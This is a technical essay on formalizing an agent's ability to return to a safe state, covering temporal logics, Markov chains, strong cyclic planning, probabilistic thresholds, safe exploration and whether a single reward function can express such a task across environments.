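The agent in the field is one step from home, but its policy never takes that step, so it fails on the fixed-policy reading. The agent in the pit of world 2 fails for the same reason. Because it never tries to climb, its policy has the same graph in both worlds, so the ladder makes no difference on this reading.

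Skalse and Abate's version of the instruction has the ability reading because they define possibility by the transition function, which does not depend on the agent's policy.

### From "able to return" to "keeps returning"

Fixing a policy turns a Markov decision process into a Markov chain, in which the probability of moving from s to t is

P(t | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) τ(t | s, a)

and nobody has anything left to choose. If the chain has finitely many states, the fixed-policy reading collapses into a requirement about what happens:

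AG EF home is true at the start state of the chain if and only if the chain visits home infinitely often with probability 1.

Suppose AG EF home is true, and let n be the number of states. From every state the chain can enter, some path leads home. A shortest such path visits no state twice, so it has at most n − 1 moves, and its probability is above zero. Let p be the smallest probability among these paths, with one shortest path chosen for each state. Since there are finitely many paths to compare, p is also above zero.

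If we divide time into blocks of n consecutive moments, the chain visits home during each block with probability at least p, whatever state it is in when the block begins. The probability that it misses home for k blocks in a row is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks to 0 as k grows. So after any given moment the chain visits home again with probability 1, and therefore it visits home infinitely often with probability 1.

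For the other direction, suppose AG EF home is false. Then the chain has some probability q > 0 of entering a state from which no path leads home. After that it never visits home, so the probability of infinitely many visits is at most 1 − q.

"Visits home infinitely often" is the LTL formula GF home. The collapse is consistent with the theorem that no LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF home, because under that theorem an LTL formula must be true of every path. The collapse holds only if we ignore paths with probability zero, such as one on which every attempt to climb a slippery ladder fails.

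A designer who wants the agent to remain able to return, and who checks this on the graph of its policy, will therefore get an agent that keeps returning. She may not get one that returns often. Suppose the agent in the pit climbs with probability 0.01 at each step, and after each climb walks back and jumps in again. The value V of being in the pit satisfies

V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.99 V + 0.01 × 0.81 V),

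which gives V ≈ 9.83 and a value of about 7.96 at home. The best policy without any requirement is worth 8.1, and the strict cycle of walking, jumping and climbing is worth 2.99. By climbing more and more rarely the agent can get as close to 8.1 as it likes without reaching it, so no policy is the best among those that pass. An agent that maximizes reward under the fixed-policy reading would be pushed toward returning as seldom as it can.

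### Two ways to avoid the collapse

The proof needs a smallest probability p, and an infinite chain may not have one. Suppose a robot moves along an endless road with stops numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where 0 is home. From home it always moves to stop 1. From any other stop it moves outward with probability 2/3 and toward home with probability 1/3. Some path leads home from every stop, so AG EF home is true.

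Let h be the probability that the robot ever gets from one stop to the stop before it. It either moves back at once, or moves outward and then has to make up two stops, so

h = 1/3 + (2/3)h².

The solutions are 1/2 and 1. The value 1 is impossible because the robot drifts outward in the long run, so h is 1/2, and from stop n the robot gets home with probability (1/2)ⁿ. Each time it leaves home, it has an even chance of never coming back. On average it is at home twice, counting the start. With probability 1 there is a last visit, even though a return remains possible at every moment.

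If the road ends at stop 100, and a robot that tries to go farther just stays there, the chain is finite and the collapse applies again. The robot then visits home infinitely often, but the average time between visits is about 4 × 10³⁰ steps. (How soon and how reliably an agent must be able to return are separate requirements.)

Even in a world with three states, the chain can be infinite if the policy depends on the time. Suppose an agent is in the field at step 1, and at each step t it goes home with probability 2⁻ᵗ and otherwise stays. Once home, it stays there. At every step it may still go home later, so it passes on the fixed-policy reading. The probability that it never does is

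(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/16) … ≈ 0.289.

The agent's chance of going home at each step shrinks so fast that its total probability of returning is less than 1. If it is still in the field after ten steps, its chance of ever going home is less than 1 in 1,000. If it instead went home with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, its chance of still being in the field after T steps would be 1/(T + 1). This shrinks to 0 as T grows, so the agent would get home with probability 1.

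A policy with finite memory, such as a counter that runs up to ten and starts again, doesn't cause this problem, because combining the states of the world with the states of the memory gives a larger but still finite chain. A program that goes on learning is harder to fit into the theorem, because its probabilities may keep changing without repeating. For example, if it explores less over time, how fast the exploration fades can affect whether it keeps returning.

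### Plans that keep trying

Researchers in automated planning arrived at the fixed-policy reading because they wanted plans that succeed by trial and error. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, give algorithms for three kinds of plan. A weak plan may reach the goal, and a strong plan is guaranteed to reach it. A strong cyclic plan may loop, but it always has a possibility of ending, and it ends only at the goal. Traverso (1999), in *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*, had already used temporal logic to define such plans and prove that an algorithm finds one whenever one exists.

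In *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis*, D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018) define a strong cyclic plan as a policy for which AG EF goal is true in the graph that contains only the policy's own moves. Staying in the pit of world 2 is therefore not a strong cyclic plan for getting home, but tossing a coin at each step and climbing when it lands heads is.

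Later work on planning relaxed the definition so that the goal only has to stay reachable until the agent first reaches it, because what the agent does afterward usually doesn't matter in planning. This is reasonable for a robot that has to open a door, but it doesn't work for the instruction about home. The agent in the running example starts at home, so it has reached its goal before it moves, and jumping into a pit with no ladder would count as a success. A safety requirement therefore needs the original AG EF version.

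A strong cyclic plan can still fail forever if the outcomes of its actions follow an unfavorable pattern. D'Ippolito and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants two coins to show heads. It picks up both coins, flips one and then the other, and starts again if either shows tails. The usual informal assumption is that the world is "fair", meaning that an action taken infinitely often has each of its outcomes infinitely often. If the results alternate between heads–tails and tails–heads, they satisfy this assumption because each coin shows both heads and tails infinitely often, but the agent never gets two heads.

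They fix this by requiring fairness separately in each state. If the agent flips the second coin infinitely often while the first shows heads, infinitely many of those flips must land heads. D'Ippolito and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a policy that picks one action in each state is a strong cyclic plan exactly when every fair run reaches the goal. For models without probabilities, this result is the counterpart of the collapse. In a finite Markov chain, runs that are unfair in this sense have probability zero, so the assumption doesn't have to be added.

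### Languages that mention policies

CTL has one E and one A, and both refer to whatever graph one evaluates them on. To state the ability reading in a single formula, one needs A to cover the paths of the policy and E to cover all the paths in the world. Baral and Zhao, in *Goal specification in presence of non-deterministic actions*, define a language, π-CTL\*, that allows this. It keeps A and E for all paths and adds Aπ and Eπ for paths that agree with the policy the agent is following. With G and F as before, the two readings become

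Aπ G Eπ F home (fixed-policy reading)

Aπ G E F home (ability reading).

Baral and Zhao also consider a goal that connects the two readings by requiring the agent's own policy to leave some chance of reaching p whenever the agent is in a state from which p can be reached. With home as p, the agent in the pit of world 2 violates this requirement because it has a ladder that it will never use. The agent in the pit of world 1 satisfies it because it has no way out. The requirement therefore doesn't forbid an agent to lose the ability to reach home. An agent that meets both this requirement and the ability reading also satisfies the fixed-policy reading.

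Baral and Zhao (2006), in *Goal Specification, Non-determinism and Quantifying over Policies*, found that π-CTL\* cannot express the instruction "guarantee reaching the goal if you can, and otherwise keep it reachable". Suppose an agent keeps repeating an action that may take it to its goal or leave it where it is. The agent obeys the instruction if this is its only action, but not if it also has an action that always reaches the goal. The reliable action adds no arrow to the graph, because the unreliable one already led to the goal. Every formula of π-CTL\* therefore has the same truth value for this agent in both cases.

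Their solution is a larger language, P-CTL\*, with operators that mean "there is a policy" and "for all policies". These operators add nothing for the weakest kind of ability. If some path leads home, the shortest one visits no state twice, so there is a policy that may follow it, and "some path leads home" is equivalent to "some policy may lead home". The operators are needed for stronger versions of the ability reading, where reaching the goal must be more than possible. In one of the paper's examples, a robot traveling to a destination must be able, at every point along the way, to make a new plan that guarantees reaching a recharging station.

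A formula that begins with the operator "there is a policy" does not test the intended policy, because the operator immediately replaces it with another. Baral and Zhao therefore restrict goals to formulas that begin with Aπ or Eπ, which refer to the paths the agent can follow under its own policy, and use the new policy operators only inside them.

They relate the need for such a language to the difference between programs and agents. Trying its best is a sensible goal for a robot whose actions may fail, but not for a sorting program. Whether the robot has done its best depends on which policies are available in its world.

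### Abilities in the presence of others

In most real settings, whether the agent can get home depends on other people and machines as well as on its own choices and chance. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, replace E and A with operators that specify who makes the choices. For example, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F home means that player a has a strategy for getting home whatever the other players do. With all the players inside the brackets, the operator is equivalent to E, and with none it is equivalent to A. If the agent is the only player, the logic reduces to CTL.

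Alur and colleagues give the example of processors that share memory, where no processor should ever be permanently blocked from reading or writing. Engineers had expressed this in CTL as the requirement that reading and writing always remain possible. Alur and colleagues point out that this guarantees only that a processor can get access if all the processors cooperate, which they call "collaborative possibility". Their own formula expresses "adversarial possibility", which guarantees access whatever the other processors do. Similarly, suppose a delivery robot's only way back is a narrow bridge, and a second robot is parked on it. The first robot has a path home as long as the second could move, but it has no strategy of its own for getting there.

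An adversarial ability also carries over from a part of a system to the whole. If a robot can get home whatever its surroundings do, it still can after the designer adds particular neighbors to the model. But a path home that exists when the surroundings are unspecified may disappear once she adds those neighbors.

The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F home is true when the agent has a strategy that keeps it able to get home. In world 1, the formula is true at home because the agent can keep out of the pit, even though AG EF home is false there. Staying in the field is one such strategy, because the second ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ lets the agent switch from that strategy to walking home.

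*Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* (Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga) examines whether a nested "can" should allow this. It considers an agent that wants to be able to take control of a shared resource whenever it needs to. The agent can wait or take the resource. If it takes the resource, it holds it for one step and then loses it for good. In the usual logic, the formula for "the agent can ensure that it can always obtain the resource at the next step" is true because the agent can wait forever, even though it can keep the resource available only by never taking it.

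In the alternative that Ågotnes and colleagues propose, strategies are irrevocable. When an agent adopts a strategy, they delete every action it doesn't choose from the model and evaluate the rest of the formula in what is left. The formula about the resource then becomes false, because an agent committed to waiting can't take the resource and one committed to taking it will lose it. For a single agent in a world without chance, this is the fixed-policy reading. They also observe that once all the players have committed to strategies, only one path remains and the operators for ability have no further effect, so the formula reduces exactly to an LTL formula, without any need for probabilities.

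Memory also matters when an agent commits to a strategy. An agent without memory does the same thing each time it is in the same state, so if its strategy is to wait, it waits forever. With memory, it can wait once and then take the resource. Similarly, an agent that rests in the field for ten steps and then goes home needs a counter if its policy is fixed. In the usual logic, memory doesn't affect which formulas are true, because the agent can change its strategy along the way.

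The irrevocable version is also harder to check. In the logic of Alur and colleagues, checking takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. With irrevocable strategies, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A note attached to the paper limits its complexity results to formulas that negate only basic facts. In *Relentful Strategic Reasoning in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Mogavero, Murano and Vardi study another variant where agents may change their goals and strategies based on what has happened so far.

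### Which reading a safety requirement needs

Ågotnes and colleagues don't consider either version wrong. A strategy can be an intention that the agent may revise or a complete description of how the agent will behave, and they note that a controller is naturally the second kind. For a safety requirement, the choice between versions depends on whether anyone will be able to change the policy when the agent needs to return to a safe state.

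An agent in training keeps changing its policy, so whether some later policy could get it out of a given state matters much more than what its present policy would do there. The ability reading is therefore the right one here, and the fixed-policy reading would make the agent return home many times unnecessarily. The same holds for a deployed robot whose operators can send it new instructions at any time.

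A space probe that has lost radio contact is a different case, because nobody can replace its program. If the program never uses the ladder, the probe is as lost as it would be in a pit without one, so only the fixed-policy reading gives any protection. That reading also suits tasks in which the agent must actually return, such as docking after repeated attempts or coming in for inspection, though for these it is clearer to require the return directly, with a deadline.

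An owner's recall button requires a combination of the two, because a robot that ignores the button still passes on the ability reading. The model should fix the robot's policy and leave the owner's choices open, and ⟨⟨owner⟩⟩F home must be true at every state the robot may enter. The same applies to a program that must leave a computer restorable. If the program deletes the backup as soon as someone starts a restore, the backup is still intact in every state before that. The full graph also contains a path on which the program leaves the backup alone, but the user can't make the program follow that path.

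## How strong an ability is required

Under the ability reading, one chain of arrows leading home is enough, however unlikely the moves along it are. A robot whose only way back is a climb that works once in a million attempts, and wrecks it otherwise, still counts as able to return. A designer will usually want more than that. Let p(s) be the highest probability of ever getting home from state s, when the agent may follow any policy:

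p(s) = max over π of Pr(the agent reaches home | it starts in s and follows π).

"Can return" may then mean any of the following:

- With positive probability: p(s) > 0, which is the same as EF home on the full graph.
- With probability at least δ: p(s) ≥ δ, for a threshold δ such as 0.9.
- With probability 1: p(s) = 1.
- Against an opponent: some policy gets the agent home whatever the opponent does.
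- Within a deadline: any of these, with "ever" replaced by "within k steps".

| The agent's way home | Some path exists | Best chance of ever getting home | Best chance within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge that collapses half the time | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A stiff door that opens with probability 0.1 per try | yes | 1 | 0.41 |
| A door that a guard may hold shut forever | yes | 0 at worst | 0 at worst |
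| The same door, but the guard leaves after 20 steps | yes | 1 | 0 at worst |

If the bridge collapses, the agent is permanently stranded, so it can return with positive probability but not with probability 0.9. The agent can keep trying the stiff door, and the chance that n tries all fail is 0.9ⁿ. This approaches 0 as n grows, so the agent eventually gets home with probability 1. Its chance of getting home within five tries is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, and it needs 22 tries to reach 0.9.

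The guard could let go of the door at any step, so a path home exists. If he held it with probability 0.9 at each step, the effect would be the same as that of the stiff door. But an opponent need not follow fixed probabilities, so a guarantee has to cover the worst case, in which the guard never lets go.

*Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of certainty. An agent wins surely if every possible outcome meets the objective, and almost surely if the objective is met with probability 1. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors to get home. At each step, a guard blocks one door and the agent tries one without seeing which is blocked. If the agent chooses by tossing a coin each time, it gets through with probability 1/2 per step, so it almost surely gets home. It doesn't surely get home, because the guard could happen to block the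 door it tries every time.

In some games, an agent can make its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes, but never equal to 1. Suppose the guard has a net that he can throw once, and at each step the agent either hides or runs for the door. The agent gets home if it runs while he waits, or if he throws while it hides, but if it runs as he throws, it is caught for good. If it runs with probability 0.01 at each step, it gets home with probability at least 0.99. No policy achieves 1, because a guard who knows the policy can throw at the first step when the agent might run. If the agent never runs, he never throws, and it never gets home. This gap depends on the agent and the guard choosing at the same time. *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) notes that, for a large class of objectives that includes reaching home, there is no such gap in Markov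 decision processes or in games where players take turns.

### Losing an ability by using it

Unlike any lower threshold, probability 1 guarantees that the agent can use the ability without losing it. Under the best return policy, p(s) is the average of p over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. If this average is 1, p must be 1 in each of them. At the bridge, the average is 0.5 because p is 1 if the gamble succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent required always to keep some chance of returning would therefore have to stay on the far bank, since trying to return could leave it with no chance.

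The designer can avoid this absurdity by applying the requirement only until she calls the agent back. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety this way: a policy for going out is δ-safe if, when a recall comes at a random time, some return policy gets the agent home with probability at least δ. In their example, a robot helicopter must be able to land safely with probability δ whenever the experiment ends, perhaps because fuel is running low.

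Their threshold δ applies to an average over the states the agent may be in when the recall comes, so it does not guarantee a chance of δ in each state. Suppose a recall comes with probability 0.1 at each step, and an agent in world 1 waits in the field before jumping and is in the pit from step 22 onward. The recall comes before then with probability 1 − 0.9²², or about 0.902. The policy is therefore 0.9-safe, even though the agent ends up in a pit with no ladder. A designer who objects to this has to apply the threshold to each state separately.

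### Deadlines and budgets

Certain return can be worthless if it takes too long, as on the road with 100 stops. Let pₖ(s) be the highest probability of getting home from s within k steps. It is 1 at home for every k, p₀ is 0 everywhere else, and for states other than home

pₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ τ(s′ | s, a) pₖ(s′).

This is the same backward search from home, with probabilities in place of marks. At the stiff door, it gives 0.1 for one try, 0.19 for two and 0.271 for three. A budget works the same way if each step uses one unit, so a robot with enough charge for five tries has a 0.41 chance of success.

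A deadline can also change which route is best. Suppose the agent can cross the bridge in two steps or take a safe road of 20 steps. With 30 steps left it should take the road, which is certain to get it home, but with 10 steps left it has to risk the bridge because the road is too long. The best return policy therefore depends on the time remaining as well as the agent's position.

### Knowing the way home

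So far the maximum has covered every policy, including ones the agent can't identify. Suppose the door home has a four-digit lock. One of the 10,000 codes opens it, so EF home is true, and the policy of entering that code gets the agent home with probability 1. An agent that doesn't know the code and has one try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. With unlimited tries it could go through all the codes, so not knowing the right one would only delay it. Not knowing the code matters much more when there is a deadline or when a wrong guess is irreversible.

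The 10,000 possible locks are states that look alike to the agent. A strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action in states the agent can't tell apart or, for an agent with memory, after histories it can't tell apart. Suppose the agent must turn left at one junction and right at a second, identical-looking junction to get home. A uniform strategy without memory or random choices can't get it home, but one with memory can, because the agent can remember having passed the first junction.

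Uniformity doesn't solve the problem of the lock, however. "Enter 4171" is a uniform strategy, and if the code happens to be 4171, it works. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) therefore separates "objective" ability, which requires a strategy that succeeds from the actual state, from "subjective" ability, which requires one that succeeds from every state the agent considers possible. The difference is in the order of the quantifiers:

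- There is a plan that works: for every possible code, some plan opens the lock.
- The agent knows a plan that works: some plan opens the lock for every possible code.

With one try, the agent has the first kind of ability but not the second. Moore (1985) pointed out in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action* that an agent making a plan must consider whether it has the information to carry the plan out, as well as whether the physical prerequisites are in place. The philosopher David Lewis used a safe to show the same ambiguity in the word "can". *Lewis's Nihil Obstat* explains that in one sense you can open a safe by dialing the right numbers, but in another sense you can't if you don't know them.

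Moldovan and Abbeel define safe exploration by how often a single return policy succeeds, averaged over the worlds the agent considers possible. They find that two other natural definitions can overstate the agent's chance of returning. The first requires only that each possible world contain some way back. In their counterexample, the agent knows that a way back exists but not whether it is the upper or the lower one, which are equally likely. The second definition averages the possible worlds into a single model and checks whether that model contains a way back. Suppose a door is equally likely to be unlocked or welded shut. In the averaged model, each try succeeds with probability 1/2, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through, but its real chance is 1/2 however long it tries. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition gives the correct answer of 1/2 in both cases.

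Checking whether agents have an ability under partial observation can be computationally very hard. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (2018) reports few decidable cases for logics that combine knowledge and strategies when agents see only part of the state but remember everything they have seen. Teams cause the difficulty, because no algorithm can decide in general whether agents with different information have a joint strategy that works.

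### The best policy and the learned one

An agent may also fail even when it knows everything it needs to know. The probability p(s) is the best possible policy's chance of reaching home from s, but a recalled agent can use only the return policy it has learned. If this learned policy, ρ, reaches home from s with probability p^ρ(s), the competence condition is p^ρ(s) ≥ δ. Because p(s) is a maximum over policies that include ρ, p^ρ(s) cannot exceed it but may be far lower. Suppose the ladder in world 2 has 20 rungs, and missing one means a disabling fall. A perfect climber always gets out, but one that manages each rung with probability 0.95 gets out with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, describes the same effect in a translator whose small risk of error in each sentence adds up to a large risk over the whole text.

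An agent can meet the competence condition and still fail on the fixed-policy reading, for example if it sits in the pit of world 2 but would reliably climb out when called.

One successful return does not show that the agent is competent. Kenny (1976), in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, used lucky successes to argue that human ability is not a kind of possibility. Mandelkern (2024) quotes his examples in *Week 1*. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime. Pope Pius XII gave English speeches he had memorized, though he couldn't speak the language. Kenny himself guessed at the spelling of "seize" and got it right half the time.

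Kenny gave two further tests. In the first, he could pick a card that was either red or black from a pack, but he could not pick a red card or a black card on request. In the second, someone who could learn German in three years can't truthfully say at a job interview that he speaks it.

EF home behaves like possibility in all three tests. If the agent gets home, it could get home. If some path reaches one of two depots, there is a path to the first or a path to the second. And if the agent can reach a place that has a path home, it has a path home. The stronger grades behave more like Kenny's abilities. An agent may get home even though p(s) was 0.001. A ferry that sails to one of two depots at random is certain to reach a depot, but it reaches each with probability only 0.5. If home is five steps from a place that is five steps away, the agent cannot get home within five steps. So Kenny's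 objection is a good reason not to treat EF home as a full account of ability, but it applies much less to versions with thresholds and deadlines.

Philosophers have replied to Kenny in several ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Brown kept possible worlds but linked each world to sets of worlds, so that one lucky success no longer proves an ability. Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Ability and Possibility* (2020) that "can" has two readings, and that an accidental success is enough for only one of them.

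Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, argues that doing something shows that one was able to do it, at least on that occasion. If a child hits the bullseye once in 1,000 throws, he thinks the chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 p.m. is 0.1%. On this view, even a fluke shows that she was able to hit it that time, though not that she can do it in general. Boylan, in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, imagines a poor player who never misses the board, and divides the board into a million numbered regions. The player will hit one of them, so if success proved ability, he would be able to hit that particular tiny region, which is hard to believe of a poor player. But Boylan agrees that after a lucky bullseye it sounds right to say that the player was able to hit it.

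A designer doesn't have to settle whether 0.001 is the chance that the child is able to hit the bullseye or a reason to say that she isn't, but does have to decide what probability is high enough and estimate it from trials. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's chance of returning is at least 0.95 takes 59 returns in a row, because a robot whose true chance was 0.95 would still have about a 5% chance of doing that. Kenny allowed that one performance may be enough if the task is too hard to do by luck, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. The lock is such a task, since a robot that enters the right code on its only try almost certainly knew it. One failure doesn't prove inability either, and the Encyclopedia gives the example of a good golfer who misses an easy putt.

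The trials must also cover the conditions in which the robot will have to return. Kikkert distinguishes control over an act in the current situation from the availability of the act across many situations. A learner driver may be able to park well in one place but not in most others. Similarly, 59 returns across a dry floor are weak evidence that the robot can return across ice.

### What each grade costs

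A weak requirement lets the agent enter nearly hopeless positions. EF home lets it rely on a climb with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and a threshold for eventual return lets it rely on a door that may take years to open. A model that omits hazards increases the danger. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compares ways of exploring terrain with a simulated rover. One method required the rover to be able to return but ignored safety, and it treated every state as reachable because the model contained a route. Another considered safety but not return, and the rover soon got stuck where no safe path led to its next target.

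A strict requirement can rule out all useful work. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down for good at each step, and "home" means being at the depot in any condition. Every trip carries some risk that the robot will break down away from the depot and have no path home, so it can guarantee that home always stays reachable only by never leaving. Requiring "always" with probability 1 instead of with strict certainty would not help. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) proves that for safety objectives, which require the system to stay within a set of states, winning surely, winning almost surely and winning with probability arbitrarily close to 1 are equivalent. "Always" therefore needs a threshold below 1 too. If the designer requires home to stay reachable throughout a 10,000-step trip with probability 0.99, the robot can make the trip,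 because its chance of not breaking down is just over 0.99. For similar reasons, Moldovan and Abbeel reject certainty as too restrictive for most environments.

Small changes in a threshold can have large effects. Suppose the ladder in world 2 is slippery, and each climb succeeds with probability 0.1. If the agent must always have a 0.9 chance of getting home within 22 steps, it may stay in the pit and earn its full return of 8.1. If the deadline is 21 steps, its chance of getting home from the pit is only 0.89, so it must stay out and earns nothing.

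Requiring competence has its own drawback, because an agent has to practice to become competent. If a robot may go only where its learned policy can already return it home reliably, it can never practice on the ladder unless a fall is harmless. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a novice helicopter pilot deals with this problem. The pilot barely lifts off and lands right away, then goes a little higher, and while still learning stays low enough that shutting the helicopter down would land it safely.

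## Why no single reward function states the task in every environment

After deciding how strong the agent's ability to return must be, a designer still has to put the requirement in a form the agent can learn from, usually a reward function. If she knows the pit has no ladder, she can penalize being in it, and if she knows it has one, she can leave the penalty out. Skalse and Abate show that no single reward function is right in both cases, but their result depends partly on what it means for a reward function to express a task.

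### A reward that depends on the transition function

Skalse and Abate state the result exactly by defining a modal reward function R(s, a, τ), which gives the reward for taking action a in state s in an environment whose transition function is τ. Their example gives +1 for reaching a goal state and −1 for entering any state from which the agent can't reach its initial state. The penalty depends on τ because τ determines which states the agent can return from.

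Most of the stronger requirements from the previous section also fit this form. The best chance of getting home from a state, with or without a deadline, depends only on the state and on τ, so a modal reward can subtract 10 wherever that chance is below 0.9. The fixed-policy reading and the competence condition don't fit, because they depend on the agent's own policy, which is not an input to R(s, a, τ). Skalse and Abate put no limits on how the reward may depend on τ, so their definition also allows rewards that have little to do with possibility, such as one that gives a bonus for waiting only if the graph has an even number of arrows.

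A reward function ranks policies by their expected return from the start. Three definitions compare the rankings that modal and ordinary rewards produce:

- An ordinary reward is *contingently equivalent* to a modal reward, given τ, if both rank all policies in the same way under τ.
- It is *robustly equivalent* if both rank all policies in the same way under every τ.
- A modal reward is *vacuous* if some ordinary reward gives the same ranking as it does under every τ.

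Theorem 3 in Skalse and Abate's paper shows that for any modal reward and any transition function, some ordinary reward is equivalent to the modal reward under that transition function (contingently equivalent). But unless the modal reward is vacuous, no single ordinary reward is equivalent to it under every transition function (robustly equivalent).

Skalse and Abate call the proof straightforward. For the first half, when τ is held fixed, R(s, a, τ) depends only on s and a, so it is already an ordinary reward. The second half follows from the definition, since a vacuous modal reward is one that has a robustly equivalent ordinary reward. The theorem alone therefore does not show that rewards fail to express the instruction about home. That also requires showing that the instruction is not vacuous, by comparing at least two environments.

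A modal reward can depend on reachability at every step and still be vacuous. Let Φ(s) be 10 if the agent can get home from s and 0 if it can't, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. In world 1 this adds a penalty of 10 for jumping into the pit, but it also adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 for every step between states from which the agent can get home. An agent that stays in the field forever loses 1 at each step, for a discounted total of 10. An agent that walks to the field and jumps loses 1, then 0.9 × 10 = 9, and then nothing, which is also 10. Every other policy loses the same total, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Skalse and Abate list such additions, known as potential shaping, among the changes that leave a modal reward vacuous, along with multiplying all rewards by a positive number that depends on τ.

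### The same trajectory in two worlds

In the running example, suppose the modal reward is the usual +1 for each step that starts in the pit, minus 10 for each step that starts in a state with no way home. The penalty never applies in world 2. In world 1, each step in the pit gives 1 − 10 = −9, so staying there forever is worth −90. Going there from home, which is two steps away, is worth 0.81 × −90 = −72.9.

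| Policy, starting at home | States visited in both worlds | Value in world 1 (no ladder) | Value in world 2 (ladder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the field and stay | home, field, field, field, … | 0 | 0 |
| Walk, jump and stay in the pit | home, field, pit, pit, … | −72.9 | 8.1 |

The modal reward ranks the field policy first in world 1 and the pit policy first in world 2, which no ordinary reward can do. Neither policy ever climbs, so each follows the same trajectory in both worlds and earns the same return under any given ordinary reward function and discount factor. An ordinary reward that ranks the pit policy above the field policy in world 2 therefore does so in world 1 too. In the modal reward, any penalty above 1 per step would work as well as 10.

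This argument assumes only that a reward is computed from what happens, so it covers much more than Markov rewards. It also applies when a policy's score is the probability that its trajectory satisfies an LTL formula. (The earlier proofs about LTL concerned formulas that had to be true of every path in a system.) The field policy scores higher under G(not pit) in both worlds, and all policies score the same under the formula "true".

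The same argument applies to rewards with memory. A reward machine is a finite automaton that follows the agent's run and changes the rewards as it goes, for example to reward visiting several places in the right order. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) defines a reward function that may depend on the whole sequence of states and actions so far. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines to tasks that involve counting, which a finite automaton can't handle in general. Both kinds of reward still depend only on the run, and the runs here are identical.

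If the reward can depend on the agent's history, the designer can require the agent to show that it can climb out of the pit before rewarding it for staying there. Suppose the agent receives −1 for each step in the pit until it has climbed out once, and +1 for each step there afterward. In world 1 its best policy is to stay out. In world 2 its best policy is to jump in, climb out, jump in again and stay. Under the original reward of +1 per step in the pit, this policy earns 0.81 + 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 6.71, which is modestly less than the 8.1 for staying the first time. A single reward can therefore have optimal policies that keep home reachable in both worlds.

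But this reward expresses a different task, in which the agent must show that it can return. In world 2, the original pit policy gets −8.1 and so ranks below staying in the field, although the agent could climb out at any time. An agent that does not know whether there is a ladder would have to jump to show this, which it must not do in world 1.

### Must one reward serve every environment?

The first half of Theorem 3 guarantees a suitable reward for each environment taken separately. Skalse and Abate argue that this isn't enough, because to write such a reward for the instruction about home, a designer would have to list by hand every state from which the start state is reachable. This would be laborious and require detailed knowledge of the environment, but much of the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks that an agent can pursue in environments nobody has described to it.

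Skalse and Abate also require a single reward to work in every environment when they study risk aversion, so they did not devise this standard to make modal tasks look difficult. They prove that a Markov reward generally can't reproduce the risk aversion that comes from applying a curved function to an agent's total return. There are exceptions, such as an environment shaped like a tree, where an agent that reaches the end of a branch stays there and earns nothing more. Skalse and Abate set these exceptions aside because the designer would have to know the environment in detail and the same reward would lead to different behavior in other environments.

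The part about listing states by hand is weaker than the rest, because a designer with a model of the environment can have a program compile the list by searching backward from home. She then writes a single rule that takes a transition function and returns a reward for each state and action. Skalse and Abate call such a rule a modal reward function. Automation removes most of the labor, but the ordinary reward it produces is still correct only for the model the program was given.

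A reward made for one world can do badly in the other. In world 2, the reward for world 1 makes the agent forgo 8.1. In world 1, the reward for world 2 leads it to a modal value of −72.9. If the probability that there is no ladder is q, the pit policy has an expected modal value of

−72.9q + 8.1(1 − q) = 8.1 − 81q,

which is positive only if q is below 0.1. A designer who must choose between the two rewards in advance should therefore let the agent jump only if she is at least 90% sure of the ladder. This is a sensible way to bet, but the reward she ends up with expresses her estimate of q along with the instruction.

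She could instead have the state record whether there is a ladder as well as where the agent is. The two worlds then become parts of one larger environment, and an ordinary reward can give −9 in a pit without a ladder and +1 in a pit with one. This works for every difference that she anticipates and the agent can observe. It fails if the ladder turns out to be rotten, or if the pit without a ladder has a tunnel at the bottom, because the larger environment's transition function then differs from the one she assumed.

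*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* shows that tasks that are not modal can also lack a single reward that expresses them in every environment. In the paper, a designer must convey a task to a learning agent through a reward. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. Given a finite list of environments with the same states and actions, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a single reward that expresses the task in all of them, if one exists. Sometimes none exists, even though each environment has a suitable reward of its own. The designer may therefore need to know exactly which environment the agent will be in.

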